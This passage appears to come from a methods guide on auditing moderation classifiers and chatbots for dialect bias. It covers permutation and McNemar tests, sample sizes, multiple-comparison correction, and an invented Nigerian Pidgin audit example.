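An audit of many dialects will always find a best and a worst, even if the system's true error rate is the same for all of them. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten dialects had 100 cases each and a true error rate of 10 percent, yet the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates averaged 9.2 percentage points.

The size of this gap follows from sampling error. If p is the error rate, n the number of cases per variety and k the number of varieties, the expected gap is roughly

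$$\text{gap} \approx d_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where d_k is the average distance between the highest and lowest of k random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The square root is 3 points for 100 cases at 10 percent, and d_k is about 3.08 for ten varieties, which gives 9.2 points. With 400 cases each, the expected gap halves to 4.6 points.

A permutation test checks whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce. It works as if the auditor wrote the outcome of each case, "error" or "correct", on a card, shuffled the cards, and dealt each variety as many cards as it had cases. The auditor then calculates the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect under equal treatment. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, and a small p-value means that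 chance is an unlikely explanation.

The large Qwen3Guard flagged 31.1 percent of harmless cases in Polish and 19.9 percent in romanized Hindi, a gap of 11.2 points. Shuffling produced an average gap of 11.6 points, so the observed gap is not evidence of unequal treatment. For missed hate, the model's gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles produced a gap that large.

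Cases that come from one template or one writer aren't independent, so the auditor should shuffle them as a block. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 implicit-hate cases per language but only about 20 templates, so the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases. An operator would likewise learn much less from fifty posts by one Pidgin writer than from one post by each of fifty writers.

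### How many texts to test

If the usual error rate is 10 percent, an operator needs about 200 independent cases per variety for an 80 percent chance of detecting one variety whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per variety. Sabadin and colleagues found that these sample sizes barely change as the number of varieties rises from five to twenty. The operator needs separate samples of harmless and harmful texts, so an audit of five varieties takes 2,000 texts to detect the larger difference and 8,000 to detect the smaller one.

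Much smaller tests give very rough estimates of the false positive rate. One of Halevy and colleagues' test sets had about 13 harmless AAE tweets. If a classifier flagged 4 of 13, the measured rate would be 31 percent, but the Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, would run from 13 to 58 percent.

### Testing the same text in two dialects

When each text exists in two versions, an operator can use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. This table gives invented results for 200 harmless posts.

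| | AAE version flagged | AAE version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English version flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Standard English version allowed | 24 | 158 |

The system flags 36 AAE versions (18 percent) and 18 standard English versions (9 percent). The 170 pairs with the same outcome give no information about which version it flags more often. In the other 30, it flags only the AAE version 24 times and only the standard English version 6 times. With b and c for these two counts, the test statistic is

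$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-6)^2}{30} = 10.8$$

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time if dialect made no difference. The operator can also reason without the formula. If dialect made no difference, each of the 30 pairs would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen about once in 700 audits. If the operator ignored the pairing and compared 36 of 200 with 18 of 200 as unrelated samples, the evidence would look weaker, because a gap at least that large would be expected by chance about once in 120 audits.

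An operator who runs McNemar's test on ten dialects at the 0.05 level has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and dialect has no effect. Lin and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by 10 to count as significant, the next below 0.05 divided by 9, and so on until one fails. McNemar's test doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of formality, so a difference can be attributed to dialect only if the texts in each pair otherwise match.

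### Recording a chatbot's replies

An auditor testing a chatbot should record wrong answers and expressions of uncertainty as well as refusals. Harvey and colleagues coded Rufus's replies separately for incorrectness and for uncertainty, such as asking for details. Both were significantly more common when questions were in Indian English or Singlish than in standard English. AAE questions drew significantly more wrong answers, but the researchers reported no significant increase in uncertainty. An auditor who counted only clarifying questions could therefore have concluded that Rufus served AAE users as well as it served users of standard English.

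A harm audit needs to sort replies into hard refusals, soft refusals, full answers, limited answers and misunderstandings, and record separately whether a guard model blocked the request. Anyanwu and colleagues warn that a model can appear safe because it misunderstood a request, so speakers of the dialect should judge whether the model understood each one, harmless or harmful. If the chatbot's replies vary, the auditor can send each request several times, but should count all replies to the same request as one case in the statistics.

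### Following posts to the final outcome

To choose between automatic decisions and review, the operator needs to measure, for each dialect, the errors among automatic decisions, how often cases go to review, how long review delays a decision, and the outcome after review. The Tamil-English study measured the system's first action but not what reviewers then decided.

An operator should measure high-confidence errors separately because those decisions are automatic and no reviewer will correct them. In *DIA-HARM*, 81.4 percent of the wrongful flags that appeared only after texts were rewritten in dialect had more than 95 percent confidence, as did 75.5 percent of the new misses. Sending only less confident decisions to reviewers would have caught few of these errors. The percentages may not carry over to real posts, because the texts were artificial and the study's error counts conflict with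 its reported rates.

To measure reviewers' mistakes, the operator can add posts with known labels to the queue without telling reviewers which ones. The labels must come from people who know the dialect well. The operator should also measure how long reviews take, both typically and for the slowest tenth, since posts in a rare dialect may wait for the one person who can read them.

### A sample audit for Nigerian Pidgin

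The figures in this example are invented. A platform in Nigeria uses the earlier review band of 0.5 to 0.9. It tests 800 harmless and 200 harmful posts in Pidgin, and the same numbers in standard English, with no more than one post per writer. Three Pidgin speakers from different regions label every Pidgin post. The harmless posts are a random sample. The harmful posts come from user reports, so they may be easier to recognize than typical abuse, and the true miss rate could be higher than the test shows.

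| Measure | Standard English | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged automatically | 16 (2%) | 80 (10%) |
| Harmless posts sent to review | 64 (8%) | 160 (20%) |
| Harmless posts that reviewers wrongly remove | 3 | 40 |
| **Harmless posts removed in the end** | **19 (2.4%)** | **120 (15%)** |
| Harmful posts allowed automatically | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Harmful posts sent to review | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |
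| Harmful posts that reviewers wrongly clear | 3 | 18 |
| **Harmful posts left up in the end** | **23 (11.5%)** | **78 (39%)** |
| Typical wait for a review | 2 hours | 9 hours |

The 95 percent interval for the rate of automatic wrongful flags is 8.1 to 12.3 percent in Pidgin and 1.2 to 3.2 percent in standard English, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Topic might explain it, however, if people use Pidgin more for jokes and arguments. To test this, the operator asks bilingual speakers to rewrite 200 of the harmless Pidgin posts in casual standard English. In 17 pairs, the system flags only the Pidgin version, and in 2 it flags only the English version. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001, which points to the language of the posts as a cause of the gap.

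The test set has a much higher share of harmful posts than the platform does, so the operator converts the test rates into daily counts for the platform. If 1 percent of 10,000 Pidgin posts a day are harmful, the system sends 2,025 posts to review and decides the other 7,975 itself. It flags 990 of those wrongly and 25 correctly. Counting the harmful posts it misses, 12.8 percent of its decisions are wrong, compared with 2.3 percent at the standard English rates.

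The operator then repeats the review stage with reviewers who speak Pidgin. These reviewers wrongly remove 8 of the 160 harmless posts and wrongly clear 5 of the 90 harmful ones. Overall, the platform now removes 88 harmless posts (11 percent) and leaves up 65 harmful ones (32.5 percent). Better reviewers helped, but the system had flagged 80 of those 88 harmless posts before any reviewer saw them.

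In a final trial, the Pidgin speakers also review every post the system would have flagged. They wrongly remove 4 of the 80 harmless ones and wrongly clear 3 of the 50 harmful ones. The platform now removes only 12 harmless posts (1.5 percent), but it needs about 3,040 reviews a day instead of 2,025. It still leaves up 68 harmful posts (34 percent), because the system allowed 60 of them without review. To catch those 60, the operator would have to lower the review threshold for Pidgin or train a better classifier, and then measure both error rates again.
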